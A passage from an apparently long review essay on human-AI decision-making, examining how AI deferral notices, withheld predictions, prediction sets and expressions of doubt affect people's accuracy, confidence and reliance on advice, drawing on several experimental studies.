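If the software's logs keep the scores, a better comparison is between examinations just below the lower cut-off, which get a "normal" tag, and those just above it, which get none. The two groups are almost equally suspicious, so if reading times jump at the cut-off, the tag or its absence is a likely cause. The comparison would have to use radiologists who read everything in the AI-supported viewer, because otherwise the software used would also change at the cut-off. It still couldn't show whether radiologists relax when they see a tag or take more care when there isn't one. It also couldn't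 measure the effect of an explicit deferral notice, because the German software doesn't give one.

### Advice and the willingness to say "I don't know"

Some people who receive a deferred case should admit that they can't settle it either. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people that tested how AI advice affects that willingness.

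Everyone answered the same six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated *Momo*. The researchers chose details that few people would remember and that their language model, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got wrong. Participants typed their answers and could decline any question. The researchers counted "I don't know", a blank or random typing as declining, but counted a hesitant guess such as "green?" as an answer.

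In Study 1a, people in the AI group could send each question to the model. The model failed to respond to about a tenth of the requests, so Study 1b and the later studies showed people wrong answers that the researchers had saved from the model. Studies 2, 3 and 4 also varied whether mistakes cost money. Half of the participants earned 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. In Study 4, the advice appeared automatically instead of on request.

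| Study | People | Pay depended on accuracy | Declined, no AI | Declined, with AI | Correct, no AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 314 | no | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b | 310 | no | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2 | 812 | no | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2 | | yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3 | 843 | no | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3 | | yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4 | 853 | no | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
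| 4 | | yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

With the advice, the share of correct answers fell by more than half in the groups that were not paid for accuracy. Some people must therefore have dropped an answer that they knew or could have worked out, because the share would have stayed the same if the advice had only replaced "I don't know" with wrong answers.

Payment made people slightly more careful. In Study 2, they asked for advice on 4.93 of the six questions with payment and 5.44 without it. In Study 3, they asked on 4.53 and 5.27. Even with payment, people who saw AI advice declined to answer far less often than people without AI. Based on the Study 4 figures, under the payment rule people would have lost an average of about 39 cents over six questions with AI and about 4 cents without it.

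Marcoccia and colleagues measured confidence only in Study 2, on a scale from 0 to 100. When participants weren't paid for accuracy, average confidence was 29.6 without AI and 75.9 with it. When they were paid, it was 37.7 without AI and 73.5 with it. People who declined to answer and then reported no confidence could account for only a small part of the gap. Even if every refusal in the unpaid group without AI came with a rating of zero, average confidence in the remaining answers would have been about 36.

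If we read the confidence scale as a percentage, the unpaid people without AI were well calibrated on average. They reported 29.6% confidence and got 28% of answers right. Those with AI reported 75.9% confidence and got 10% right.

The researchers suspect that asking about confidence in Study 2 encouraged people to guess, and they left the question out of the later studies. In Study 2, 17% of the answers in the unpaid group without AI were refusals, compared with 32% to 44% in the other studies.

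#### How much of this applies to deferral?

These experiments compare advice with no advice, so they are only indirect evidence about deferral notices. But they suggest that showing people an AI answer that is likely to be wrong can make them both more confident and less willing to admit that they don't know. Withholding the answer should avoid both effects.

It is unclear whether a notice would bring people back to the refusal rates of the groups without AI, because nobody told those groups that an AI had abstained. A person who reads that an AI couldn't answer might find it easier to admit that she can't either, and decline more often than she would have alone. Or she might take the notice as a request for an answer and feel that she has to give one.

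Confidence could also affect how often people seek a second opinion. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), people who were more confident in themselves handed fewer tasks to an AI, even after the analysis controlled for how accurate they thought the AI was. If the same holds for asking a colleague, a notice that makes people less confident would lead to more second opinions, which would be useful only when people have good reason for doubt.

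The film questions are also an extreme case because the advice was almost always wrong, whereas the wildlife AI would have been right on more than half of the images it deferred. Marcoccia and colleagues haven't tested whether people stop answering "I don't know" as readily when the advice is usually correct. It isn't a mistake to decline less often because the adviser is good.

### An experiment that would isolate effort

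To find out whether a notice works through effort, an experiment has to control how long people look, as well as measure it. People look longer at images they find hard, so long looks may accompany wrong answers even when looking longer helps. A mediation analysis of looking time, like the one Hemmer and colleagues did for self-efficacy, would have this problem.

The camera-trap task would suit the purpose. Participants would know that an AI sorts the images and sometimes defers. Each image would appear equally often with no message and with "AI model deferred", in random order after a practice round. For half of the images, participants could look as long as they liked. The other half would stay on the screen for six seconds, and participants could answer only after that.

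If the notice helps only because people look longer, it should raise accuracy when they control the time and make no difference when everyone gets six seconds. If it helps just as much when time is fixed, longer looking can't be the reason. People might then be searching more of the image in the same time, which an eye tracker could detect. They might also be more willing to say "animal", which would increase both false alarms and the number of animals found.

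Also showing people the message "This image is hard", with no mention of an AI, would test the other half of Bondi and colleagues' explanation. If this message raises looking time and accuracy as much as the deferral notice does, people are probably responding to the hint about difficulty. If the notice has a larger effect, that would suggest it matters to people that an AI has left the decision to them. If the message makes people guess sooner, that would be a reason not to stress a case's difficulty in notices.

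Participants should rate their confidence on only some of the images, chosen at random, in case being asked changes how they answer. Only a separate group should be able to hand images over to someone else. People would mostly hand over the images they found hardest, so their accuracy on the rest would rise even if they hadn't looked more carefully.

Passing also needs its own payment rule. Under the rule in the film experiments, a participant who guesses on a yes-or-no question breaks even on average, so she never gains by passing. If a correct answer earned 10 cents, a wrong one nothing and a pass 7 cents, she would earn more on average by passing whenever she was less than 70% sure.

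The main test would need at least about 300 participants, each judging 20 images in each of the four combinations of message and viewing time. That would give an 80% chance of detecting a 3.5-point gain that disappears when viewing time is fixed. The number is a minimum because the calculation assumes that the notice's effect doesn't vary between people or images.

A single session wouldn't show whether extra effort lasts. Participants in the galaxy experiment stayed equally accurate over 150 images, but they were competing for a bonus and saw no notices. Screening radiologists read hundreds of images a week. To find out whether they stop responding to a notice, a clinic would have to show it on a random half of the deferred examinations and record reading times over several months.

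## Should the notice come with the AI's uncertain prediction?

An AI that defers a case usually has a prediction for it, which a designer can include in the notice or leave out. In theory, a person who knows how reliable the prediction is can decide at least as well with it as without it, because she can give it little or no weight. The argument for leaving it out is that people give it the wrong weight. On the wildlife images, people who saw only the notice were about three percentage points more accurate than people who also saw the prediction.

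A much larger experiment found that showing uncertain predictions made almost no difference. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2025, revised August 2026), Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky had 3,501 American adults check facts with the help of an AI.

### Checking facts beside a probability

Participants read statements that annotators had written from Wikipedia pages, about 65% of them true. They used a slider to rate how likely each statement was to be true, and a rating above 50% counted as answering "true". The screen also showed the AI's probability that the statement was true and a link to a Google search.

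The probabilities came from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, without internet access. The researchers calibrated them, so that about 70% of the statements shown with a 70% probability were true. Participants earned 35 cents for each correct answer, plus a chance at $20 that grew with their accuracy, and they saw the right answer after every statement.

The researchers measured effort by how long people took, whether they clicked the search link, and whether they reported using an outside source. In the first stage, 1,501 people judged 30 statements each and always saw the AI's probability. They took 47 seconds per statement on average and used outside sources for 64% of them. In the second stage, 2,000 other people judged 40 statements each, eight under each of five designs, in random order.

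### Finding the best design from one curve

Researchers can't test every way of dividing cases between an AI and people and revealing or hiding the AI's predictions, so Agarwal and colleagues used the first stage to work out which were worth testing.

1. They plotted how often people were right at each displayed probability $x$, and called this curve $V(x)$. When the AI showed 50%, people got 62% of statements right. When it showed 81%, they got 79% right.
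2. They compared the curve with what the AI would score alone, which is the larger of $x$ and $1-x$. People did better than the AI when it showed between 33% and 69%. Outside that range, the AI did better without them, so the best design lets it decide those cases.
3. For the cases left to people, they worked out whether to show the probabilities. If the AI hides them, people know only the average for the whole group. The gain from showing them is therefore

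$$\mathbb{E}[V(x)] - V(\mathbb{E}[x]).$$

This gain can't be negative if $V$ is convex, meaning that it curves upwards like a bowl. The measured curve was close to convex, so showing the probabilities should never do harm on average. But the curve was also nearly flat between 33% and 69%, where people were deciding, so the two terms are almost equal and showing the probabilities gains very little.

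Economists call a curve like $V$ a *sufficient statistic*, because the designer needs no other facts about how people think or how hard they try. This requires the strong assumption that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see. A displayed 57% must have the same effect however it is worded, and whether the AI assessed this particular statement at 57% or is repeating the average for a mixed group. A sentence like "the AI defers to you" might have an effect of its own, which the assumption rules out, so the researchers presented every message as a probability. Their experiment therefore tests whether to show a prediction, but not whether to announce a deferral.

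### A gain of 0.2 points

The second stage tested the best design with automation, the best one without it, and three simpler designs. Times in the table are averages over all statements, counting those the AI decided as zero seconds.

| Who decides, and what people see | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy | Human time per statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI decides confident cases; people see its probability on the rest | 75.1% | 74.9% | 20 s |
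| AI decides confident cases; people see a fixed 57% on the rest | 74.8% | 74.7% | 16 s |
| People decide everything and see the AI's probability | 73.5% | 72.3% | 45 s |
| People decide everything and see one of three probabilities | 73.2% | 72.5% | 45 s |
| People decide everything and see a fixed 65% | 67.3% | 68.9% | 48 s |

The AI alone would have scored 73.3%. The score was higher when the AI decided the cases it was confident about and people decided the rest than when either worked alone. Showing people the AI's uncertain predictions added only 0.2 points (p = 0.44).

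If the p-value comes from an ordinary two-sided test, the 95% interval for this gain runs from about −0.3 to +0.7 points. The best design leaves about 45% of the statements to people, so the gain on those statements is about half a point, with an interval from roughly −0.7 to +1.6. Showing the predictions could be slightly harmful or modestly useful, but an effect of several points in either direction is unlikely.

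When people can see the AI's probabilities, it is worth sending them a few more borderline statements, so the first design in the table uses about a quarter more human time than the second. The extra work comes to over an hour per 1,000 statements and gets two more of them right.

The three-probability design is closer to a hospital where clinicians decide every case. It shows people one of three probabilities, which roughly mean "likely false" (24%), "uncertain" (57%) or "likely true" (81%), and it worked as well as showing the exact figures. When people saw only the fixed 65%, they correctly judged 61% of the "likely false" statements, 64% of the "uncertain" ones and 74% of the "likely true" ones. Seeing the group's own probability raised their accuracy to 73% for "likely false" statements and 78% for "likely true" ones. For "uncertain" statements, the first-stage curve predicts 64%, the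 same as before. So nearly all the value of the AI's help came from its confident predictions, which a selective system would show anyway.

The least accurate prediction was for the fixed 65%, where people did 1.6 points better than the curve predicted. This is probably because people also found the statements the AI was confident about a little easier, even when they couldn't see its confidence. This slightly violates the assumption behind the method.

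People in the two fixed-probability designs saw the same uninformative number for eight statements in a row, not a blank space or a notice that the AI had deferred. Agarwal and colleagues told them that each block came with a different AI fact-checker, but don't report telling them that some of the fact-checkers' real assessments were hidden. Participants might have noticed that the number never changed.

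With a better AI, the choice would matter even less. The researchers estimated that GPT-5.6 Sol, a much newer OpenAI model, with web access, would leave only 13.9% of statements to people, mostly ones near the edge of the range where people do better. The best design would then beat the AI alone by 0.4 points. These estimates come from the first-stage curve and the new model's answers, and nobody in this experiment has yet checked facts with the newer model.

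### People trusted themselves too much

When the AI was confident, people would have done better to copy it. Agarwal and colleagues found that they didn't mainly because they overrated their own information, rather than because they distrusted the AI. Of the statements that first-stage participants rated as certainly false, 29% were true, and 16% of those they rated as certainly true were false.

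A simple model makes the difference concrete. Let $s$ be the probability that a person's own information supports, $x$ the AI's probability and $p$ the person's final answer. Converting each to log-odds gives

$$\operatorname{logit}(p) = b \cdot \operatorname{logit}(x) + c \cdot \operatorname{logit}(s).$$

If the two sources of information are independent, both weights should be 1. The researchers estimated $b = 0.8$ for the AI and $c = 1.6$ for people's own information. With those weights and nothing else to go on, a person treats her own 70% as about 80%, and the AI's 70% as about 66%. In a more flexible analysis, correcting people's overconfidence would raise their accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting their neglect of the AI would raise it by 0.1. (The researchers hadn't planned these analyses in advance.)

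Professionals may instead give AI advice too little weight. In earlier work by Agarwal and other co-authors, radiologists gave the AI a weight of 0.26 and their own information a weight of 0.87, so an AI probability of 70% would move them about as much as 56% should. Discounting advice that heavily reduces the risk from a doubtful prediction, but also the benefit of a good one.

People also worked less when the AI was confident, taking about 40% less time at a displayed probability of 100% than at 50%. Their effort hardly fell when the AI was uncertain. For probabilities between 25% and 75%, seeing the AI's figure instead of the fixed 65% reduced the time people took by one second, which could be chance, and reduced their use of outside sources by three percentage points. The estimated quality of their own information didn't change. Showing an uncertain probability, at least in this form,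 doesn't seem to make people stop looking for information.

### Why did predictions do harm on the wildlife images?

Showing the AI's prediction without a notice lowered people's performance on the wildlife images by about 1.8 points, while showing uncertain probabilities did not detectably lower the fact-checkers' performance. Arithmetic explains some of this apparent conflict between the two experiments.

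Suppose people get a share $h$ of the cases right without advice, the AI would get a share $p$ of the same cases right, and a share $r$ of people adopt the AI's answer whatever it is. Then accuracy with the advice is

$$(1-r)\,h + r\,p = h + r\,(p-h).$$

Indiscriminate copying therefore lowers accuracy whenever the AI is less accurate than the person on the deferred cases, and a good deferral rule selects such cases. On the wildlife images, $p$ was 50% and $h$ was about 58%. The results suggest that about 16% of people copied the AI. At that rate, the formula gives a loss of 1.3 percentage points, which is most of the loss in the experiment.

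On the statements that the best fact-checking design left to people, the AI was only about four points less accurate than they were. The same 16% would then lower their accuracy by about 0.6 points, which is just inside the interval for that experiment. So the fact-checkers may have been nearly as easy to mislead as the people looking at wildlife, but with a smaller loss of accuracy.

#### How the researchers chose the cases

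Part of this gap comes from how the researchers picked the cases. When Bondi and colleagues tuned their deferral rule, an individual person was right on 96.1% of images and the AI on 97.2%. The rule deferred only 1% of images, and both the person and the AI did far worse than usual on those, even before the researchers balanced the AI's right and wrong answers. The fact-checking design deferred nearly half of the statements to people without balancing them, including many on which the AI's leaning was useful.

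To find out which result applies to its own system, a hospital could start by measuring $p$ and $h$ on the cases the system defers. If the AI does much worse than the clinicians on those cases, its predictions will help only if clinicians use them very selectively.

#### A probability or a bare label

People can benefit from a less accurate adviser if they follow it more often when it is right than when it is wrong. Knowing how uncertain each prediction is should help them do this, but participants in the wildlife experiment saw only "no animal present" or "animal present", with no number showing how uncertain the prediction was.

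Suppose a volunteer thinks there is a 70% chance that an image contains an animal, but the AI predicts that there is none. The AI was right nine times out of ten in her practice round, so she takes the prediction to be 90% reliable. If her judgment and the AI's are independent, her estimate should fall to about 21% by Bayes' rule, and she changes her answer. If she knew that the AI is right on only 57.7% of deferred images, her estimate would fall only to about 63%, and she would keep her answer.

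The deferral notice partly conveyed this uncertainty, since people who saw both messages seem to have largely ignored the prediction. But "deferred" treats every prediction as equally doubtful, while a probability lets people ignore a 52% and give some weight to a 68%. The probabilities must be calibrated on the deferred cases themselves, because a displayed 68% that is right only half the time would mislead people in the same way as the bare label. The fact-checkers also had the advantage of seeing the right answer every time, so they could learn how far to trust a displayed 57%.

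#### Errors in common

People and the AI tended to fail on the same wildlife images, but this overlap doesn't explain the average loss from indiscriminate copying, which depends only on how often each is right overall. Overlap matters when people try to combine the advice with their own judgment. If a shadow leads both the volunteer and the AI to the same wrong answer, the AI's agreement makes her more confident without giving her new evidence.

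The fact-checkers had more to add because their assessments, when made without the AI's help, were only weakly correlated with its own (0.20 for false statements and 0.13 for true ones). They could search the web, while the model relied on its training. A person and a model judging the same blurry photograph have much less chance to correct each other because they see the same evidence.

These explanations are compatible, and the two experiments differ in all three respects. A study could at least test the effect of the number by showing the same deferred images to two groups, one with a bare label and the other with a calibrated probability.

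### A shortlist instead of a single answer

When a case has many possible answers, the AI can narrow them down without choosing one. A *prediction set* is a list of labels built to contain the right one with a chosen frequency, such as 90% of the time. *Conformal prediction* produces such lists by setting a threshold on cases with known answers. The set for a new case $x$ contains every label $y$ whose score $\tau(x,y)$ reaches that threshold:

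$$\Gamma(x) = \{\,y : \tau(x,y) \ge \tau_{\text{cal}}\,\}.$$

When a model lists the possible labels for a case, the lists for hard cases are long and not much use. With one common method, a model that sorted photographs into 100 categories listed more than 15 labels for a fifth of the photographs. Babbar, Bhatt and Weller (2022), in *On the Utility of Prediction Sets in Human-AI Teams*, proposed deferring some cases to people without showing them a list. Removing hard cases from the calibration data raises the threshold for listing a label, so the lists for the remaining cases get shorter. In their simulations with artificial expert labels, deferring 20% of the photographs cut the average list from 3.75 labels to 2.36.

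They also ran two experiments with people. In the first, with 30 online workers, those who saw lists found the model more useful and trusted it more than those who saw its single best guess, but both groups got 76% of the photographs right. In the second, 60 people labelled 15 photographs. One group saw a list for every photograph, while the other saw shorter lists for 12 of them and no list for the three that the system deferred. The second group got 76% right, compared with 67% for the first.

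Most of that nine-point gain came from the shorter lists. On the 12 photographs with lists in both groups, accuracy was 88% against 81%. The published averages imply that accuracy on the three deferred photographs was about 28% against about 10%. That difference is large, but it contributes only a little over three of the nine points because only three of the 15 photographs were deferred.

The deferred photographs also made hiding look better than it normally would. Babbar and colleagues chose photographs whose lists left out the right answer, so anyone who picked from the list was bound to be wrong. In the first group, 93% of the answers were wrong labels from the list. A working system can't single out the wrong lists, so some of those it hides would contain the right answer and might have helped. The researchers don't describe what the screen showed in place of a list, so it is unclear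 whether people knew that the model had deferred or just saw a photograph without suggestions.

Prediction sets also add little for yes-or-no questions, because an uncertain model would return the set "yes or no", which is equivalent to a deferral notice. They are more promising for a patient with several possible diagnoses, since "pneumonia or heart failure, probably not COPD" narrows the possibilities without favouring one answer.

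### Reasons for and against

In *guided deferral*, the AI gives reasons along with the case it hands over. Strong, Men and Noble (2025), in *Trustworthy and Practical AI for Healthcare*, built a system in which a language model reads a radiologist's report on a spinal scan and judges whether it describes a narrowing at a particular place. The model decides the clear cases itself. When it is uncertain, it passes the case to a person, along with a probability, the best reason to think the narrowing is present and the best reason to think it isn't.

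The participants were 20 biomedical researchers who didn't specialise in spinal disorders. After seeing examples of the model's output and its past performance, each of them judged the 30 cases it was least sure about, roughly 5% of the test set. They answered each question before receiving any guidance, and saw the guidance only if their answer differed from the model's. They could then change their answer.

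All 20 became more accurate, and on average they ended up ahead of the model. They also didn't just give in. Whether they changed an answer depended on whether the model was right, which is the selective use that the wildlife participants didn't manage. (The statistical test for this seems to count each answer as independent, although the same 20 people gave all of them.)

The reasons may not be what helped, however. When guidance appears only after a person disagrees with the model, it reveals the model's answer to a yes-or-no question. It also gives people a second look at exactly the cases where either they or the model must be wrong. Strong and colleagues didn't include a group that saw "the model disagrees" without reasons, or a group that only got a second chance to answer. The procedure also can't correct an error that the person and the model share, because nobody gets guidance after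 agreeing with the model.

Asking for the person's own answer first may be the most useful part of the design. The wildlife participants could see the prediction before forming their own view, while these researchers had already committed to an answer and could weigh the model's argument against it. The researchers also knew that a model would sometimes respond, and that the lack of a response at first was part of the procedure, so they could infer nothing from it about the answer.

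Banerjee, Teso and Passerini propose an approach called *learning to guide*. As Strong and colleagues describe it, a language model writes guidance for clinicians interpreting medical images, and the clinicians decide every case. This avoids having to choose which cases to defer, but Strong's team objects that it saves the clinicians no work. It also doesn't settle whether clinicians should see the AI's uncertain prediction, since written guidance can favour one diagnosis as strongly as a prediction does.

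### Hiding predictions in simulations

Medical researchers have also studied suppression, as in the emergency department simulation by Brown and colleagues. A simulation like this uses an assumed value for $r$ in the formula above and takes $h$ from old records. It can estimate how much damage bad predictions would do if people copied them at that rate, but it uses the same $h$ whether or not clinicians know that the system is hiding something. The extra misses among the clinicians tested by Jabbour and colleagues suggest that $h$ may fall when they know, so an estimate of the benefit of suppression should account for a possible drop in $h$ on the hidden cases.

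## Does withholding some advice change how people use the rest?

Seeing an AI withhold its advice on some cases may change how people treat the advice it gives on others.

If an AI withholds its least reliable advice, the advice that people still see is right more often, so they should follow it more readily. It is less obvious whether they would also use the remaining advice differently if its quality stayed the same.

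### Eight financial decisions

In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) tested this with a preregistered experiment, recording their hypotheses before collecting the data. They recruited 600 Americans online and analysed data from 455, after excluding people who failed checks for bots, attention or understanding of the instructions.

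Each participant made eight decisions about personal finance, such as how to invest $20,000 of retirement savings for 30 years. Every decision had four or five options, of which two were good (for the retirement savings, a target-date fund or a mix of stock and bond funds) and the rest were clearly worse. Participants chose an option, saw the AI's response and could then change their answer. They never learned whether they had been right.

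One randomly assigned group read that the AI would give a recommendation on every decision. The other read that it would do so only when its advice would be highly valuable, and would otherwise show "No advice available". This message replaced the advice on two tasks, which the researchers picked at random from the third to sixth. The AI's advice was sound whenever it appeared.

On the last two tasks, both groups got advice. The AI always recommended a good option that the participant hadn't chosen, and the researchers counted how often people switched to it. They expected the result to depend on how much expertise people felt they had, so they had asked everyone beforehand to rate statements such as "I know how to make complex financial decisions" from 1 to 5. They classed the 115 people who averaged at least 3.67 as experts.

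These self-perceived experts were only a little better at the tasks. About 80% of their initial choices on the first two were good, compared with 74% for the others. But they were much more confident, at about 75 out of 100 compared with 56.

| | AI always advised | AI sometimes withheld advice |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted later advice, experts | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Accepted later advice, others | 73.4% | 68.1% |
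| Burden of using the AI (1 to 5), experts | 2.64 | 2.14 |
| Burden of using the AI (1 to 5), others | 2.81 | 2.81 |
| Final answers correct, tasks 3 to 6, experts | 85% | 82% |
| Final answers correct, tasks 3 to 6, others | 93% | 84% |
| Final answers correct, tasks 7 and 8, experts | 78% | 87% |
| Final answers correct, tasks 7 and 8, others | 90% | 85% |

With the AI that sometimes withheld advice, acceptance was 15 points higher among experts and five points lower among everyone else. In the main test, these two effects differed (p = 0.027, or 0.016 after adjusting for initial confidence, response times and similar factors).

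The experiment gives stronger evidence that experts and non-experts respond differently than it does for the direction of either group's response. The fall among non-experts was not significant (p ≈ 0.25 with the adjustments). The paper doesn't report a separate test of the overall rise among experts, but its unadjusted model implies a p-value of about 0.07 and a 95% interval from roughly −1 to +31 points.

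With a lower cutoff for counting as an expert, the difference between the groups was smaller and no longer significant, although an analysis that used the whole scale did find it (p = 0.032).

Across all participants, acceptance was about 64% with either AI. A bank that tested such a system on its customers and looked only at the average would conclude that withholding advice made no difference.

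### Experts stopped listening to the AI that always advised

Withholding some advice seems to have kept experts' acceptance of the rest from falling, rather than raising it. Wolczynski and colleagues looked only at tasks where an expert's first choice was a bad one, so that the AI had something to correct. Before the first task on which the two groups were treated differently, experts accepted 57% of corrections from the AI that always advised and 61% from the AI that sometimes withheld advice. Afterwards, they accepted 41% and 67%, respectively.

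The gap at the end is significant (p = 0.013), but the evidence is weaker for the decline that withholding supposedly prevented, from 57% to 41% (p = 0.08). The whole analysis uses only 182 answers.

Experts in the two groups reported similar confidence in the AI's advice on the last two tasks (76 and 78 out of 100) and in their own first choices (69 and 70). This counts against the idea that people accepted more advice because seeing it less often made it seem more reliable or made them doubt themselves.

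The researchers' explanation is that using advice takes effort. The AI's recommendations typically ran to 150 to 250 words, and someone who already has a firm view must read the argument, compare it with her own and decide which to trust. After enough of this, she may stop making the effort. Withholding some of the advice gives her a rest. Someone who feels unsure gets no such rest, because she still has to solve a problem she finds difficult, now without help.

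The questionnaire at the end partly supports this. Experts who had seen some advice withheld agreed less with statements such as "Understanding the AI was mentally demanding", while non-experts reported the same burden whether or not advice had been withheld. But in the researchers' mediation analysis, the lower burden accounted for only about 2.3 of the 15 percentage points by which experts' acceptance rose.

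The paper's conclusion that relief from this burden explains the different effects on experts and others is too strong. It rests on the finding that almost no effect of withholding remained once the analysis had allowed for burden. But the analysis assumed that any remaining effect was the same for everyone, so a rise among experts and a fall among the others could cancel out. The direction of cause is also uncertain, because people answered the questionnaire after all eight tasks. Someone who had just rejected several recommendations might well say that it was hard to know when to rely on the AI.

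### Less advice, or less contradiction?

The two groups also differed in how often the AI contradicted them. When one group saw "No advice available", the other group's AI recommended a good option other than the participant's own, even if her first choice was just as good. Over the first six tasks, the AI that always advised disagreed with people about three times on average, and the other AI about once. An expert who keeps choosing well but is repeatedly told to choose something else may reasonably start to ignore the AI. Contradiction takes more effort to deal with than confirmation, so the extra disagreement could also explain the difference in burden.

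Wolczynski and colleagues checked whether experts who had met more disagreement from the always-advising AI accepted less advice later. They did not, and acceptance fell, if anything, more among those who had met less disagreement. But the estimate is very imprecise because there were only 55 of these experts. Its 95% interval is consistent with two extra disagreements lowering acceptance from 53% to 28% or raising it to 76%, so disagreement could still have caused the whole gap. A cleaner comparison would have the always-advising AI confirm a good choice on those two tasks.

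The treatment also included an explanation that people read beforehand. One group read that any advice it saw would be "high-confidence, high-value input", which could make people accept more of it even if they never saw any withheld. The researchers argue against this because the two groups of experts started out with similar acceptance. But that stage produced so few answers that the true starting difference could be anywhere from about −24 to +32 points. The experiment measures the combined effect of reading the explanation and having some advice withheld. Wolczynski and colleagues say they intended this, since real users would normally get both.

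### Does more acceptance mean better decisions?

Accepting advice doesn't always improve a decision. In nearly two-thirds of the last two tasks, the participant had already chosen a good option, so switching to the other good option gained her nothing. Accuracy is therefore a better measure than acceptance of whether withholding advice helped.

On the tasks where the AI withheld some of its advice, people gave fewer correct answers as a result. The advice was always sound, so hiding it could only remove chances to fix a mistake. Based on the accuracies in the table, non-experts lost an average of about a third of a correct answer per person over tasks 3 to 6 and another tenth over the last two. Experts lost about an eighth over tasks 3 to 6 and gained back slightly more over the last two, although much of that gain was already visible in their first choices, before they saw the AI's advice.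 Overall, withholding advice in this experiment made little net difference to the accuracy of people who considered themselves experts and lowered everyone else's.

A working system would do better than this if it withheld mostly bad advice. Withholding advice at random separated people's reactions from the quality of the advice, but it removed the main reason for building such a system. It would also have misled participants who believed the instructions, which would matter in a clinic. They would have taken "No advice available" to mean that the AI had little to add, when it could have corrected about a quarter of their choices.

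### Advice only when it is likely to help

Noti and Chen (2022), in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, did let the quality of the advice vary. Each of their 1,096 online participants estimated how likely each of 50 criminal defendants was to break the terms of pretrial release by missing court or getting arrested again. Participants always gave their own estimate first. An algorithm might then show its estimate, in which case they could revise theirs.

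For one group, a second model determined when to show the algorithm's estimate. It was trained on 6,250 predictions by earlier participants, and it used the participant's own estimate to help predict when the algorithm was likely to be closer to the truth than the person. Other groups never saw the advice, always saw it, saw it on random cases, or saw it only when the algorithm was closer. That last condition requires knowing the outcome in advance, so it only shows how much a perfect rule could achieve.

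Noti and Chen measured how much people used the advice by the share of the distance they moved towards it:

$$\text{influence} = \frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{first estimate}}{\text{advice} - \text{first estimate}}.$$

A value of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it. The two accuracy scores in the table run from 0 to 1, and the quadratic score penalises large errors more heavily.

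| When the advice appeared | Linear score | Quadratic score | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.560 | 0.719 | – |
| Always | 0.578 | 0.770 | 0.32 |
| On random cases (about 25%) | 0.578 | 0.755 | 0.77 |
| When the model expected it to help (37%) | 0.622 | 0.781 | 0.81 |
| When the algorithm was in fact closer (39%) | 0.653 | 0.825 | 0.79 |

People who got advice only when the model predicted it would help made better predictions than people who always got it. Giving advice on random cases did not produce this gain, so the benefit came from choosing the right cases.

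People moved more than twice as far towards advice that came only sometimes. This was true even in the group with random cases, who were told the choice was random and so had no reason to think the advice was better than usual. Within that group, people who happened to see less advice also moved further towards it, which Noti and Chen call a "scarcity effect". They suspect people get used to constant advice and stop paying attention to it. That would fit the falling acceptance among the self-perceived experts in the financial tasks.

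However, the amount of advice wasn't entirely random, because the system also skipped the advice whenever a participant's first estimate already matched the algorithm's. A person who had come to think like the algorithm would therefore see less of its advice, and that similarity in thinking might lead them to follow the rest more readily. Noti and Chen acknowledge that presenting the algorithm as an "assistant" may also explain part of the gap between the groups.

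#### The effect on people's own estimates

Advice can change how people judge the cases on which they get none. The algorithm never estimated a defendant's risk at zero, but people working without it did so 10.5% of the time, and they were more accurate than usual when they did. People who always saw the algorithm's estimate gave zero in only 2.2% of their first estimates, while those who saw it only when the model predicted it would help did so in 11.0%. This is a good reason to withhold unneeded advice in a system that sometimes defers, because people need their own judgment when the AI gives no advice.

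When the system withheld its advice, participants moved on to the next defendant without seeing any message. In the groups where advice depended on its expected or actual benefit, the advice came with a warning that the participant's current estimate was likely to have a high error. Participants who had seen that warning a few times could take its absence as approval of their estimate. They would usually have been right, but in about a fifth of the cases where the learned model withheld advice, the algorithm's estimate was closer to the truth than theirs.

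The learned model also changed the kind of mistakes people made. If an estimate above 30% counts as "high risk", people in the learned-model group wrongly flagged 23% of the defendants who kept to their terms, compared with 38% in the group that always saw advice. But they missed 51% of the defendants who broke their terms, compared with 42%. The experiment can't show whether people became too relaxed when no advice appeared or the advice they did see lowered their estimates too far.

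### Does the wording matter?

The message "No advice available" leaves unclear whether the AI was uncertain, had nothing useful to add or had broken down. Clinicians in the abstention experiment saw "the model defers to you", which at least makes clear that the decision is theirs. Nobody has compared such messages directly, so the closest evidence comes from AI systems that give an answer while marking it as uncertain and from chatbots that refuse a request.

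#### "I'm not sure, but…"

In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 404 online workers eight difficult yes-or-no questions about medicine. Participants could search the web, and most also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine that was right on half of the questions. For two groups, a random half of the AI's answers opened by expressing doubt, in the first person for one group ("I'm not sure, but it seems…") and impersonally for the other ("It's not clear, but it seems…").

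| | AI, no doubt expressed | "I'm not sure, but…" | "It's not clear, but…" | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the same answer as the AI | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
| Correct answers | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |
| Willingness to use the AI (1 to 5) | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 | – |

The first-person wording made people agree with the AI less and answer more accurately. An exploratory analysis suggests that the accuracy gain came from rejecting more of the AI's wrong answers. The impersonal wording had smaller, non-significant effects in the same direction. The two wordings didn't differ significantly from each other in agreement or accuracy, so these results don't establish that an AI should say "I". People were also less willing to use the system with the first-person wording than with the impersonal wording.

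The improvement may have spread to questions where the AI expressed no doubt. In the first-person group, people got 75.7% of questions right when the AI expressed doubt and 73.6% when it didn't, both about ten points above the group that never saw any doubt. The comparison is rough because the figures come from separate statistical models. If the comparison holds, occasional admissions of doubt made people more critical of everything the AI told them, which was useful with an AI that was wrong half the time. With an AI whose remaining answers were nearly all right, the same caution could make people reject good advice.

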